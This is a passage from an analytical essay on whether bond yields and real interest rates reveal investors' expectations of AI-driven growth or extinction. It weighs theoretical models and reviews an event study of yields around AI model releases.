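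Slow-moving forces that affect saving can also hide the effect of growth on interest rates. In *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, Rachel and Smith could account for about four percentage points of a 4.5-point fall in real interest rates around the world. Slower expected growth may have contributed recently, but they gave more weight to ageing populations, greater inequality, heavy saving by emerging economies, and weaker investment as machines got cheaper and governments built less. Because so much changed over the same decades, researchers could miss a real effect of half a point in interest rates per point of growth, or find one that doesn't exist.

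On balance, Chow and colleagues' evidence suits the question better than the older studies do, because it uses long maturities and forecasts that people actually made. But almost all of it comes from small changes in growth. They removed observations in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, because these seemed unreliable. Applying the result to a jump in growth from 2% to 30% therefore means extrapolating far beyond the data.

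### Do people save less when they expect a shorter life?

No comparable test of the hazard term exists, because nobody has a reliable record of how extinction risk has changed. The closest evidence comes from people who learned something about their own chances of survival.

In Malawi, a new treatment for AIDS reached some areas before others. Where it raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. An experiment there gave accurate information to people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live, and they then invested more in crops and livestock. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to about sixty, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. When deaths in childbirth fell suddenly in Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, each additional year of life expectancy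 came with a 3% increase in years of education.

These studies are more convincing than the Cold War surveys because the researchers could compare people whose prospects changed for reasons unrelated to their characters. Their results are also all in the direction the theory predicts. But expecting to die young is different from expecting everyone to die. A farmer who expects to die young may still save for his children, which weakens the response. Extinction would remove that motive too. On the other hand, Huntington's disease makes people ill for years before it kills them, so it reduces the value of a degree even to those who live long enough to use one.

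The step from lower saving to higher interest rates is also untested. One person saving less out of fear has no effect on the market. But if everyone tried to save less, borrowers would have to compete for a smaller supply of savings, and the real rate would rise until enough people were willing to lend. How far it rose would depend on how many people took the danger seriously.

### Real yields since 2022

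Long-term real yields have risen a lot since then. The American thirty-year real yield rose from −0.4% at the start of 2022 to 1.6% at the end. By July 2026 it was at its highest since the Treasury reintroduced thirty-year TIPS in 2010. The ten-year real yield, also 1.6% at the end of 2022, reached 2.9% at the auction of November 2026.

If a higher perceived risk of extinction explained the whole 1.3-point rise in the ten-year yield, investors would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years by about 12 percentage points. If higher expected growth explained it, they would have raised their forecast of yearly growth by 1.3 points with γ at 1, or by about 2.5 points with γ at the cross-country estimate of 0.53. Neither change would be absurd, given what happened in AI during those years.

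But the rise is easy to explain without AI. Chow and colleagues attribute most of the 2022 increase to high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. These raised short-term real rates, and probably also the term premium, the extra return that investors want for the risk that rates will change while they hold a long bond. Government deficits can raise the premium further, since investors have to be persuaded to hold more bonds. And the November 2026 yield was only the highest since 2002, when hardly anyone was pricing in transformative AI, so a yield that high isn't by itself a sign that investors expect transformative AI or extinction.

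Yields in 2026 are also still too low to match the more dramatic forecasts. Cotra's probabilities implied a thirty-year real rate of 5.9%. In July 2026 the nominal thirty-year yield was 5.06%, so the real rate could have been as high as 5.9% only if investors expected prices to fall for decades. The Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates. Official forecasters don't expect a large increase either. According to BNP Paribas, the International Monetary Fund projects that the average ten-year real rate in the G7 will rise from 0.8% in 2024 to 1.3% in 2027–30, compared with an average of 1.0% between 2007 and 2016.

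AI can also raise real rates by increasing demand for investment, even if the amount people would save at any given rate stays the same. If companies expect AI to make new equipment more profitable, they will want to invest more. Suppose AI companies want to borrow an extra 2% of national income to build data centres, and each one-point rise in the real rate leads households to save more, and other borrowers to borrow less, by a total of 1% of national income. The real rate then has to rise by two points to free enough money for the data centres.

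Andrews and Farboodi note that people in policy circles have proposed this as a reason for AI news to raise interest rates. They cite a February 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas on AI companies' borrowing, and a May 2026 Barron's report on warnings by Austan Goolsbee of the Federal Reserve. They found, however, that yields fell around the release of new AI models. Uncertainty could also weaken the effect. A company that can't undo an investment may wait until it knows more, and borrow less in the meantime.

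Investment demand makes a rise in yields harder to interpret. A company might borrow to build data centres because it expects good profits for five years, or because it fears losing customers to a rival, without believing that living standards will change much. Its borrowing would still raise rates. Wachter and Wachter (2026), whose work Andrews and Farboodi summarise, instead try to infer beliefs from the spending itself. They argue that the scale of American technology companies' AI investment, together with industry forecasts, implies high expected GDP growth, though with great uncertainty.

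Comparing bonds of different maturities may help distinguish the two causes. A wave of construction should mainly raise rates for the years when companies are building, whereas expectations of lasting growth should also raise the implied rates for lending in the 2040s. At the end of 2022, ten-year and thirty-year real yields were both 1.6%, so the implied rate for the final twenty years of the thirty-year bond was also 1.6%. Investors were therefore demanding no extra return for the period in which most forecasters expected transformative AI to arrive.

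### Leases that last for centuries

Few bonds last longer than thirty years, but some claims on housing do. In England and Singapore, a buyer can own a home outright, as a freehold, or buy a lease that lasts between 99 and 999 years. The difference in price between a freehold and a hundred-year lease on a similar home is what buyers pay today for the use of the home after the hundred years are over.

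If rents grow at a steady rate and buyers discount them at a steady, higher rate, the part of a freehold's value that comes after year N is

share = e^(−kN)

where k is the discount rate minus the growth rate of rents. A hundred-year lease that sells for 10% less than the freehold implies a k of 2.3% a year. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2015) compared sales in both countries and found that hundred-year leases did sell for more than 10% less, which they translate into a discount rate below 2.6%. Chow and colleagues call the estimates in this literature surprisingly low. So buyers attach real value to rents that neither they nor their children will live to collect, and they wouldn't do that if they were sure that humanity would be gone.

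But the evidence doesn't rule out a high risk of extinction, because a small yearly risk adds up over a century. If extinction accounted for 0.8 percentage points of the discount rate, the chance of it happening within a hundred years would be 55%. A near-term danger is even harder to detect. Suppose k is 2%, so that a hundred-year lease sells for 13.5% less than a freehold, and buyers then learn of a 50% chance that humanity will die out in exactly twenty years. Both prices fall by about a third, because buyers may get only twenty years' use from either. The gap between them shrinks only from 13.5% to 10.2%, and differences between the homes could easily hide such a change.

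House prices are also slower to correct than bond prices. Nobody can sell a London flat short, so an investor who thinks buyers are paying too much for ownership in the twenty-second century can do little except decline to buy. The sales took place before 2015, so they don't show what buyers think of modern AI. But anyone who repeated the study with sales from 2026 could use them as a baseline to check whether buyers were paying less for ownership in the distant future.

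## Why might interest rates stay low even if investors expect either?

Chow and colleagues infer from low real interest rates that investors expect neither a boom nor extinction. The inference fails if investors could expect either one and still lend at low rates. Most of the objections concern γg, the growth term in the formula for the real rate, and only one directly concerns extinction.

### A small chance of ruin

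Suppose an investor thinks there is a 75% chance that AI will multiply her consumption by ten within thirty years and a 25% chance that it will cut her consumption in half. On average, she expects to consume about 7.6 times as much as she does now.

Assume as before that marginal utility falls with the square of consumption, and ignore impatience. A dollar is then worth a hundredth of its present value to her after the boom and four times its present value after ruin. A thirty-year bond that pays $1 is worth

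0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 4 = $1.0075

She would pay slightly more than a dollar for it, so the yield is about zero. If she were certain of being 7.6 times richer, the yield would be 13.5%. Her precautionary saving against ruin cancels the whole effect of expected growth.

Ruin has such a large effect because, like the collapses discussed earlier, it can change a bond's price by a percentage several times its own probability, which a boom can't do. If a bond would otherwise cost $1, each percentage point in the chance of ruin adds three cents to its price, so a 17% chance of ruin can offset a 50% chance of even the largest boom.

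The cancellation depends on γ.

| γ | Yield if certain to be 7.6 times richer | Yield with 75% boom, 25% ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 20.3% | −2.3% |

The possibility of stagnation, which Chow and colleagues added to their model, lowers interest rates much less than the possibility of ruin, because an extra dollar in a stagnant economy is worth about as much to investors as it is now. Expected growth's upward effect on rates is completely offset only if investors also fear getting poorer.

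Investors could fear losing their own income even if they were sure the economy would boom, because AI might make a few owners enormously rich while everyone else loses their wages. Chow and colleagues doubt that growth of 30% a year could happen without benefits spreading through the whole economy. They may be right about the eventual outcome, but some chance of being left out is enough to worry an investor.

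She also has to be unable to insure herself. If she could buy a broad stake in whatever AI makes valuable, she would profit from the boom that eliminated her job. The objection therefore depends on incomplete markets, in which some risks cannot be insured or traded. That is plausible, since nobody sells insurance against the obsolescence of human labour, and shares bought now may turn out to be in the wrong companies.

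If fear of ruin keeps rates down, the gap between the expected returns on shares and bonds should also widen, as it does when people fear any other collapse. A low real rate without a wider gap would more likely mean that investors don't expect much from AI.

### New things to buy

Growth makes an extra dollar less valuable because people buy what they want most first. The economist Philip Trammell objected that AI might invent products so good that even very rich people would still badly want more money. A wealthy man in 1800 had already bought most of what could improve his life, but he would have found plenty of uses for his money in a modern hospital.

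To see how much this would take, suppose that new products raise the usefulness of an extra dollar by n a year. The real rate becomes

r = ρ + δ + γg − n

leaving out the term for uncertainty. If consumption rises tenfold in thirty years and γ is 2, an extra dollar would normally lose 99% of its value. New products would have to make it a hundred times more useful than it would otherwise be, which means an n of about 15% a year for three decades.

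Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* quotes a version of the argument by Nicholas Decker, who points out that televisions have become much better as well as cheaper. If goods keep improving at the same price, a dollar will buy more enjoyment later, which is a reason to save it.

Better goods alone don't guarantee this, however. If everything becomes twice as good, a dollar buys twice as much, but its owner also lives twice as well and needs the improvement less. The value of her dollar changes by a factor of

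2^(1 − γ)

The dollar's value halves if γ is 2, stays the same if γ is 1, and rises only if γ is below 1. The cross-country comparison by Chow and colleagues gave a γ of 0.53, which would make the dollar 39% more valuable, so Decker's conclusion is possible. But errors in the data could have made that estimate too low.

The calculation also assumes that the official price index misses the improvement in goods. If statisticians instead record better goods as a fall in prices, TIPS pay out fewer dollars, and their yields should rise with growth as usual.

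Commenting on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a forum post about the same idea, Trammell himself wrote that new goods have historically slowed the fall in the value of extra spending but not reversed it. His best guess was that investors who expected AI to make them much richer would also expect to value extra money less. If so, low rates are still evidence that most investors don't expect powerful AI soon, though the rate alone isn't enough to determine what they believe.

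He allowed that longer life could be an exception. If money could buy an extra healthy century, even a billionaire might want to save more for it. How much more depends on the price of the treatment, whether the second extra century costs more than the first, and how much people care about years so far away. The treatment would also affect bond prices now only if investors already believed in it.

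If new goods explain low rates, people should be saving eagerly even though they expect to be rich. Share prices would rise, because companies' profits would grow quickly and investors wouldn't discount them more heavily. Fear of ruin, by contrast, would lead investors to prefer bonds to shares.

### A race for capital

The economist Caleb Maresca has built two models of what happens when AI takes over people's jobs. The prospect of this raises interest rates sharply in one model and lowers them in the other.

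In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that on the day transformative AI arrives, it replaces all human workers and growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI workers. In his main case, households get AI workers in proportion to the capital they own when the AI arrives.

Capital therefore has two returns. Suppose a machine earns 2% a year, and owning it also raises a household's expected share of AI wages, a gain worth another 8%. Households would then refuse to lend at much less than 10%, because they could buy machines with the money instead.

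| Source of AI forecast | One-year rate, no race | One-year rate, race | Thirty-year rate, no race | Thirty-year rate, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

The race hardly changes who ends up with what, because all the households in the model start with the same wealth and beliefs and so all save more. At first they save about 80% of output, whereas without the race they would run down their capital. This makes present consumption scarce, which is another way to see why interest rates are so high.

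Maresca admits that such saving rates are extreme and says that real-world frictions would moderate them. His result also depends heavily on the assumption that the number of AI workers is fixed, so a household can gain only at others' expense. If extra saving paid for more data centres, and so for more AI workers, it would be an ordinary investment rather than competition over a fixed supply.

The other assumption is that bonds don't count as wealth when the AI workers are shared out. A bondholder could surely sell her bonds and buy a stake in AI, unless the change came too quickly. If bonds counted as much as machines, lenders wouldn't need the additional 8%. The bond rate would equal the ordinary return on capital, which falls in the model as households accumulate machines, so the same race could lower interest rates.

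### A rush into bonds

Maresca's later model reaches that result in a different way. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces his summary, in which the riskless rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The equity premium, the extra return that shares pay over safe assets, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields on bonds of every maturity fall slightly, even if AI spreads very quickly.

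Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* describes a model in which some people have no access to risky capital. Workers in this group who depend on their wages save more to protect their purchasing power, and their savings push the riskless rate down.

A simple example shows how far apart workers and owners could be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that automation arrives within ten years, and that it halves a worker's consumption and multiplies an owner's by ten. With γ at 2 and no impatience, a bond that pays $1 in ten years is worth

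to the worker: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = $2.50

to the owner: 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1 = $0.505

Even if the economy as a whole booms, the people most eager to buy bonds are those heading for poverty. Their buying will raise bond prices and so lower interest rates, although each bond they buy makes them a little less eager to buy another.

Now suppose the worker can buy AI shares that pay $10 if automation arrives and $1 if it doesn't. One share is worth 0.5 × 10 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = $20.50 to her, so she would put her savings into shares and want far fewer bonds. Maresca's two models predict opposite effects on interest rates because everyone who fears for their wages can buy the capital that would replace them in the 2025 model, while many people can't in the 2026 model.

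The 2026 result also requires a limit on owners' borrowing. Owners would like to sell bonds to workers at almost any price above 50 cents and invest the money in capital, but doing so without limit would bring the bond price back down. *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline*, which uses a model without AI, suggests one limit. As capital becomes concentrated among fewer shareholders, they carry more debt relative to what they own and their consumption becomes more volatile, which gives them their own reasons to want safety.

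It is unclear how well the assumption fits real savers. Many workers can buy a share fund, but they can't buy everything that would gain from AI. That restriction is also central to Chen's model of AI share prices. People with no access to shares usually have little money for bonds either. The mechanism can move Treasury yields only if a large group of people with substantial savings keep them in deposits and bonds, from habit or because they distrust the stock market.

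Maresca says that his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That range is wide, from one-year rates of 16% to safe rates of nearly zero. Anyone who wants to infer beliefs about AI from bond yields must first decide who is buying the bonds and what else they could buy.

### Richer owners who save more

A third model, from Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), attributes low rates to saving by capitalists rather than workers. In it, workers own nothing and spend their wages. AI does some of their tasks, so a growing share of income goes to capitalists, who save more as they become wealthier.

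Caballero gets this behaviour by assuming that capitalists enjoy being wealthy for its own sake as well as for what they can buy. Once the economy has settled down, the real interest rate is

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the capitalists' wealth and θ measures how much they enjoy it. Suppose ρ is 4% and θW is 1, which makes the rate 2%. If AI triples their wealth, θW becomes 3 and the rate falls to 1%. With θ at zero, the rate would be 4% however rich they were.

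The economy can settle in a state with little capital and hardly any AI, or in one with a lot of both and a lower interest rate. Investors who price everything correctly never move it from the first state to the second, because the prices that would justify so much building make sense only once the capital exists. But investors can move it by mistake if they overestimate the returns on AI, which raises share prices and leads companies to build. If they notice their error after enough capital is in place, prices fall but the economy stays in the second state. If they notice too early, it returns to the first.

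Demand for investment raises the interest rate during construction, and the rate falls afterwards. Suppose it starts at 2.5%, rises to 4% for ten years of construction and then settles at 1.5%. If investors foresee this path, the ten-year yield rises by 1.5 percentage points, while the thirty-year yield falls slightly, to 2.3%. An analyst who looked only at thirty-year bonds would conclude that little had changed.

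In Caballero's model, AI lowers the implied rates for lending in the 2040s, so expectations of lasting growth might not raise them.

But his final state is a richer economy that has stopped growing. Consumption there is constant, so the γg term is zero and love of wealth only has to offset impatience. If growth continued at 30% a year, capitalists would need an immense love of wealth to keep lending at 1%. The model explains how AI could raise living standards in a one-off leap and leave rates low afterwards, which is a smaller change than the explosive growth in Chow and colleagues' calculations. Its numbers are purely illustrative, so they can't be used to estimate how far rates would fall.

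### A safer borrower

Even if growth raises the riskless real rate, yields on US government debt could fall. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by the economist Hanno Lustig with Kung and Paron, argues that faster growth brings in more tax while government spending barely changes, so the Treasury is better able to repay its debts.

The argument starts from rules of thumb published by the Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts the federal budget. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion of revenue, but its mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care, falls by only $43 billion. Spending falls so little because retired people's pensions follow prices rather than wages, and the cost of health care for the old depends mainly on how many old people there are. By the same rules, faster growth would raise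 revenue by much more than spending.

Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth over thirty years would add $1.3 trillion to the value of government debt, about 4% of its market value. They estimate that nominal yields would fall by 0.7 percentage points if investors fully priced this in. An extra half a percentage point of yearly growth would hold the debt at about 124% of national income in 2055 instead of 172%.

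A Treasury bond pays a fixed number of dollars, so better public finances can make those payments safer but not larger. Yields might then fall because investors expect less inflation, demand a smaller term premium for holding long bonds, or pay more for the convenience of an asset they regard as safe. Lustig, Kung and Paron attribute roughly two-fifths of the fall in yields to inflation, slightly more to the term premium and the rest to convenience. Lower expected inflation would reduce the yield on ordinary Treasuries but not on TIPS.

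They assume that growth raises the riskless real rate, roughly one for one in the long run. The $1.3 trillion gain already accounts for that rise. With discount rates held constant, the gain would be $2.5 trillion.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The breakdown by cause adds up to a full percentage point, not 0.7. The valuation also depends entirely on what happens from 2055 onward, because under the official forecasts the government's budgets before then are worth minus $12.5 trillion to bondholders. The calculation sets the value of the later years at the amount needed to match today's market price.

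Congress could also give the windfall away. Tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years. AI also might not help the budget the way ordinary growth does, since a government that relies on taxing wages would lose revenue if machines did the work. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) therefore examines federal debt under various combinations of faster growth, job losses and a larger share of income for capital.

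The effect of a safer borrower could easily outweigh the ordinary rise in rates when growth improves slightly, but not when growth jumps to 30%. Investors' fear of inflation and default can fall only to zero, while the growth term keeps rising with growth. With γ at 1, a lasting jump to 30% growth adds 28 percentage points to the rate, several times the entire nominal yield on a Treasury bond in 2026.

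If faster growth is making the Treasury a safer borrower, its yields should fall relative to those of companies whose debts were already very safe, which gives one way to check the explanation.

### Saving for the worlds in which people live

None of these arguments makes expecting extinction a reason to lend at low interest rates. Some people argue separately that it is one, on the grounds that a sensible person plans for the worlds in which she survives, since her savings make no difference in the others. Similarly, a card player who can win only by drawing an ace might play as if the next card will be one.

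Suppose an investor has $2 million to spend over this decade and the next, can save at a real rate of zero, and sees a 20% chance of extinction between them. If she saves for the world in which she lives, she will spend $1 million in each. According to the formula, she should instead spend until

u′(this decade) = S × R × u′(next decade)

where S is the 80% chance of survival and R is what a saved dollar grows to, here $1. With γ at 2, she spends $1.056 million now and leaves $944,000 for later.

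The chance of survival, S, affects the value of her future spending but not her present spending. A holiday she takes this decade is worth something to her even if extinction follows, but money she saves for the next decade is worth something only in the four out of five cases where she survives. The card player has no equivalent to the holiday, because nothing she does now has any value to her unless she wins the hand. The rule does work for a choice between shares and cash, as in Art Cashin's story, because both would pay later and S cancels.

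If everyone followed the formula, the interest rate would have to rise to about 2.2% a year. At that rate, R is 1/0.8, or $1.25, and people are content to spend evenly.

The argument can still describe what people do, even if it is poor advice. Following the formula is worth only as much to our investor as a 0.3% rise in spending, so she might well not bother. If savers who own half the wealth ignored the danger, the rate would rise by about 1.1 percentage points instead of 2.2.

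Another version of the argument is consistent with the formula. Some people care mostly about things that need a future, such as seeing their children grow up or finishing a life's work. If spending today also seemed pointless to them unless humanity survived, S would appear on both sides of the equation and cancel, so the risk of extinction wouldn't make them want to spend more now.

If most people thought this way, fear of death would have no effect on saving. The studies in Malawi and the Cold War surveys are evidence against this as a general rule, although none of them measured fear of extinction itself.

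### What the objections leave standing

Fear of ruin, new goods, both of Maresca's models, Caballero's wealthy savers and a safer Treasury can each keep yields from rising when investors expect growth. A risk of extinction still raises yields, because a lender who may not live to collect wants compensation whatever she expects if she survives. In the example of boom and ruin, adding a 20% chance of extinction within thirty years lowers the bond's price from $1.0075 to $0.806. Its yield rises by 0.74 percentage points, exactly as much as it would if the investor expected neither boom nor ruin.

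Extinction risk can raise interest rates by less when people value wealth for its own sake. In Caballero's formula, the yearly risk of extinction is added to ρ. With θW at 3, one extra percentage point of risk raises the rate by a quarter of a point if wealth stays the same, and by a full point if consumption stays the same.

If people save only for futures in which they survive, expecting extinction would not raise interest rates. They would still want to borrow against a boom they expected to enjoy, so expecting rapid growth would still push rates up.

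Expecting extinction can raise interest rates even when the effect is hard to see in yields. For a 50% chance of extinction by 2036 to fit the ten-year real yield of November 2026, the other components of the rate would have to total about −4%. Fear of a large fall in consumption could make them that low. Suppose investors thought that, if they survived, their consumption had a 22% chance of halving by 2036 and would otherwise stay the same. With γ at 2 and impatience of 1% a year, they would accept a yield of 2.9% despite the 50% chance of extinction. It seems unlikely that many bondholders were that pessimistic, but the yield alone can't rule it out. News that made extinction look more likely and changed nothing else would still push yields up.

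## What have bond yields done when new AI models were released?

Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields fell when new AI models were released. In the simplest theory, yields should rise when a new model makes extinction or very fast growth look more likely. Changes in yields over a few weeks are easier to interpret than the level on any one day, which depends on impatience, fear of ruin and much else besides beliefs about AI. If investors learn something about AI on many separate dates, unrelated news should roughly average out across those dates, and the average change in yields may then show the effect of AI news.

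### Thirty releases in three years

The sample covers releases from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to December 2025. The models come from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies whose models most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people vote on which model's answer is better. Counting only major updates to each company's main series gives 30 dates, 16 of them in 2025.

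A release shows investors what a new model can do and how fast the field is moving. But some people find out before the release. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, and British and American government institutes tested another OpenAI model, o1, before its release. Andrews and Farboodi therefore measured yields from 15 or 30 trading days (about three or six weeks) before each release until the same number of days after it.

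These windows overlap a great deal. The thirty longer windows add up to 1,830 days, in a period with only about 800 trading days. To deal with this, Andrews and Farboodi treat each day's change in a yield as the sum of the effects of all the releases whose windows include that day:

change in yield on day t = sum over nearby releases of α(j) + noise

Here j is the number of days since the release (negative for days before it), and α(j) is the typical effect of a release on that day. Adding up the α's from the start of the window gives the total change. The method assumes every release affects yields in the same way and on the same schedule. It can't do much to separate the effects of releases that are very close together, as in November 2025, when OpenAI, xAI and Google all released models within six days.

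On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond by about 3%. MIT Sloan's summary of the research wrongly reports that bond prices fell, which would have fitted the simplest theory.

Yields fell on TIPS as well as on ordinary Treasuries, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. The timing is harder to explain, because yields started falling 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which is earlier than METR got its copy of GPT-4.5. Rumours may have spread that early, but something other than the releases could also have been moving yields.

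### Could it be chance?

Yields would also show some average rise or fall around thirty dates picked at random. The permutation test therefore compares the change in yields around the real release dates with the changes around 5,000 random sets of trading days, each with as many days in each year as there were real releases. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect. If 100 of the 5,000 random sets show a bigger fall than the real dates, the p-value is about 0.04. That is 2%, doubled because an equally unusual rise would also have counted as a finding.

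The permutation test assumes that release dates are effectively random within each year. But companies respond to their rivals, so releases may cluster more than randomly drawn dates usually do. Three releases in one week are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and a test that treats them as separate can overstate a result's statistical significance.

The time-shift test keeps the real release dates, including their clusters, and shifts the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It then compares the actual fall in yields around the releases with the falls found after each shift. The test relies on yield changes behaving in much the same way throughout the period, but not on any assumption about the release dates. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to leave out releases after 7 July 2025.

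They tested many bonds, so one was likely to look unusual by luck. To correct for this, they compared the largest change among all the bonds with the largest change in each placebo comparison. The corrected p-values from the permutation test are 0.039 for the 15-day windows and 0.132 for the 30-day windows. The time-shift test gives 0.080 and 0.150.

Only one of these four p-values is below 0.05, the usual threshold. Andrews and Farboodi explain that doubling the smaller p-value allows for the choice between two windows, which turns 0.039 into 0.078. The time-shift results may be weaker because clustering made the permutation test's results look stronger than they were, or because fewer releases were left to study. The thirty releases give only suggestive evidence that yields fell.

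### Faster and slower progress

Some releases impress people and others disappoint them, so averaging across all releases may mix opposite reactions. Andrews and Farboodi separated the two kinds of release using a Metaculus question, answered by more than 1,900 people, about when the first general AI system will be announced. To count, a single system must pass a demanding version of the Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge.

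For each release, they compared the median forecast 15 trading days before with the median 15 trading days after. The expected date moved earlier for 17 releases, which they call "faster", and later for 13, which they call "slower". The table gives corrected p-values for the changes in yields.

| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 faster | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
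| 17 faster | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 slower | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 slower | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The fall in yields comes almost entirely from the faster releases, and for those it is much harder to attribute to chance. A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, but another test addresses this directly by ranking the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then comparing the rankings. For ten-year TIPS the correlation was 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1, meaning that yields tended to fall most when forecasters brought the date of general AI forward most. The corrected p-value for all bonds was 0.003 with 15-day windows and 0.441 with 30-day windows.

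The correlation is better evidence than the average fall, because ordinary economic news is unlikely to change forecasts of general AI. Surprising inflation reports might happen to come out near several releases and lower yields, but to produce the correlation, their timing would also have to match the changes in forecasts. The correlation can't show that the releases themselves caused the effect, because the forecasts and yields cover the same six weeks. If a rival announced something impressive ten days after a dull model came out, the dull model would be counted as having brought forecasts of general AI forward.

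Andrews and Farboodi tested the result in several ways. One worry was March 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic both released models four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank had frightened investors. Leaving out any single date made little difference. When they left out certain pairs or trios of dates, yields still fell, but the result was no longer significant. The fall at longer maturities remained significant after they controlled for economic surprises, share-market volatility and the tone of the news. It also remained significant when they drew the random dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, Treasury auctions or technology conferences instead of from all trading days.

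Around the faster releases, real yields fell most on the shortest-maturity TIPS. If investors had changed their minds only about the 2040s, short-term yields would hardly have moved. This pattern looks more like a change in what investors expect the Federal Reserve to do over the next few years. AI news may change those expectations too, but then much of the reaction concerns the near future.

### Why disappointing releases didn't raise yields

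Yields didn't rise on news of slower progress, although they should have if news of faster progress lowers them. None of the usual explanations for the fall accounts for this. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the slower releases weren't bad news, because the Metaculus question covers only when AI will pass a particular threshold, not how capable it will eventually become.

They support this with another Metaculus question, on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040.

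| Releases | Probability rose | Probability fell | No change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 faster | 7 | 1 | 9 | +1.3 points |
| 13 slower | 3 | 1 | 9 | +0.5 points |

On this measure, even the slower releases were mildly good news. But by autumn 2023 the forecast was consistently above 95% and had almost no room to rise, so nearly all of the change comes from the two slower and five faster releases in 2022 and 2023. Dividing the change among only these seven releases gives an average rise of roughly three points for each slower release and a little over four for each faster one. This small difference, based on seven dates, does little to explain why yields fell around one group and not the other.

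The asymmetry may also be due to chance. Thirteen releases is a small sample, and yields are noisy enough to hide a modest rise. When Andrews and Farboodi split the sample by period, yields fell around the slower releases in some periods and rose in others.

### Did the chance of an extreme outcome change?

Andrews and Farboodi calculated how the ratio between the prices of ordinary Treasuries and TIPS changed around all thirty releases, using the 30-day windows. The ratio would have stayed the same if investors had merely come to see an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) as less likely. It hardly moved at short maturities, but at longer ones the price of ordinary Treasuries rose relative to that of TIPS, which suggests that investors expected less inflation in the long run.

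The paper is too confident when it claims to "strongly reject" the idea that a change in the chance of an extreme outcome explains everything. The movement is only marginally significant at maturities of nine years and above, though its significance increases with maturity. The results at different maturities also aren't separate confirmations, since they are neighbouring points on the same two curves.

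The result also relies partly on the slower releases, around which yields didn't fall significantly. Break-even inflation fell at every maturity around those releases, often by a marginally significant amount. Around the faster releases, where yields did fall, it fell by a marginally significant amount only at the longest maturities. So the evidence against a single cause is weakest for the releases where there is a fall in yields to explain.

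Even a decisive result would show only that a change in the chance of an extreme outcome wasn't the sole cause of a move in yields, and that change could still be the main cause. Suppose that around a release the twenty-year Treasury yield falls by 0.12 percentage points and the twenty-year TIPS yield by 0.08. A lower chance of extinction can't explain the extra 0.04-point fall in the Treasury yield, but it could explain all, some or none of the 0.08-point fall that the two yields share.

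The extra 0.04 doesn't have to reflect expected inflation either. TIPS are harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasuries, so in weeks when investors are nervous, they may prefer ordinary Treasuries and push those yields down further. The theory behind the ratio test doesn't include this preference.

### From yields to beliefs

To estimate how much investors would have had to change their minds, Andrews and Farboodi used the rates for lending in the distant future that TIPS prices imply. They looked at lending from year ten up to year twenty, and compared changes in these rates around releases with changes around all dates. In a simplified version of the theory, with symbols as before,

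change in rate = γ × (change in expected growth) + (change in yearly chance of an extreme outcome) − ½γ² × (years beyond ten) × (change in uncertainty)

Uncertainty here means the variance of investors' beliefs about long-run growth. Its effect increases with the length of the loan, while the other two effects are the same for loans of any length, so they can separate uncertainty from the rest by comparing loans of different lengths. They found that rates for all these loans fell by about the same amount, 0.098 points, and concluded that uncertainty played very little role. Only 1.3% of random sets of dates gave a larger fall.

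The equation can't separate lower growth from a lower chance of an extreme outcome, so they calculate each as if it were the only cause. The last row of the table adds a case outside their simplified model, a collapse that halves consumption but leaves bonds intact.

| If this were the only change (γ = 2) | Per release | Total over 30 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly growth | −0.049 points | −1.47 points |
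| Yearly chance of extinction or abundance | −0.098 | −2.93 |
| Yearly chance of a collapse that halves consumption | +0.033 | +0.98 |

The figures for a single release are plausible, since an investor might easily lower her growth forecast by 0.05 percentage points. The totals in the first two rows are much harder to believe.

If growth would normally be 1.8% a year, subtracting 1.47 points leaves about 0.3%, which is close to permanent stagnation. If γ is 0.53, as estimated from Chow and colleagues' cross-country data, the reduction would be about 5.5 points, and investors would be expecting the economy to shrink every year. Share prices in those years show no sign that investors were so pessimistic.

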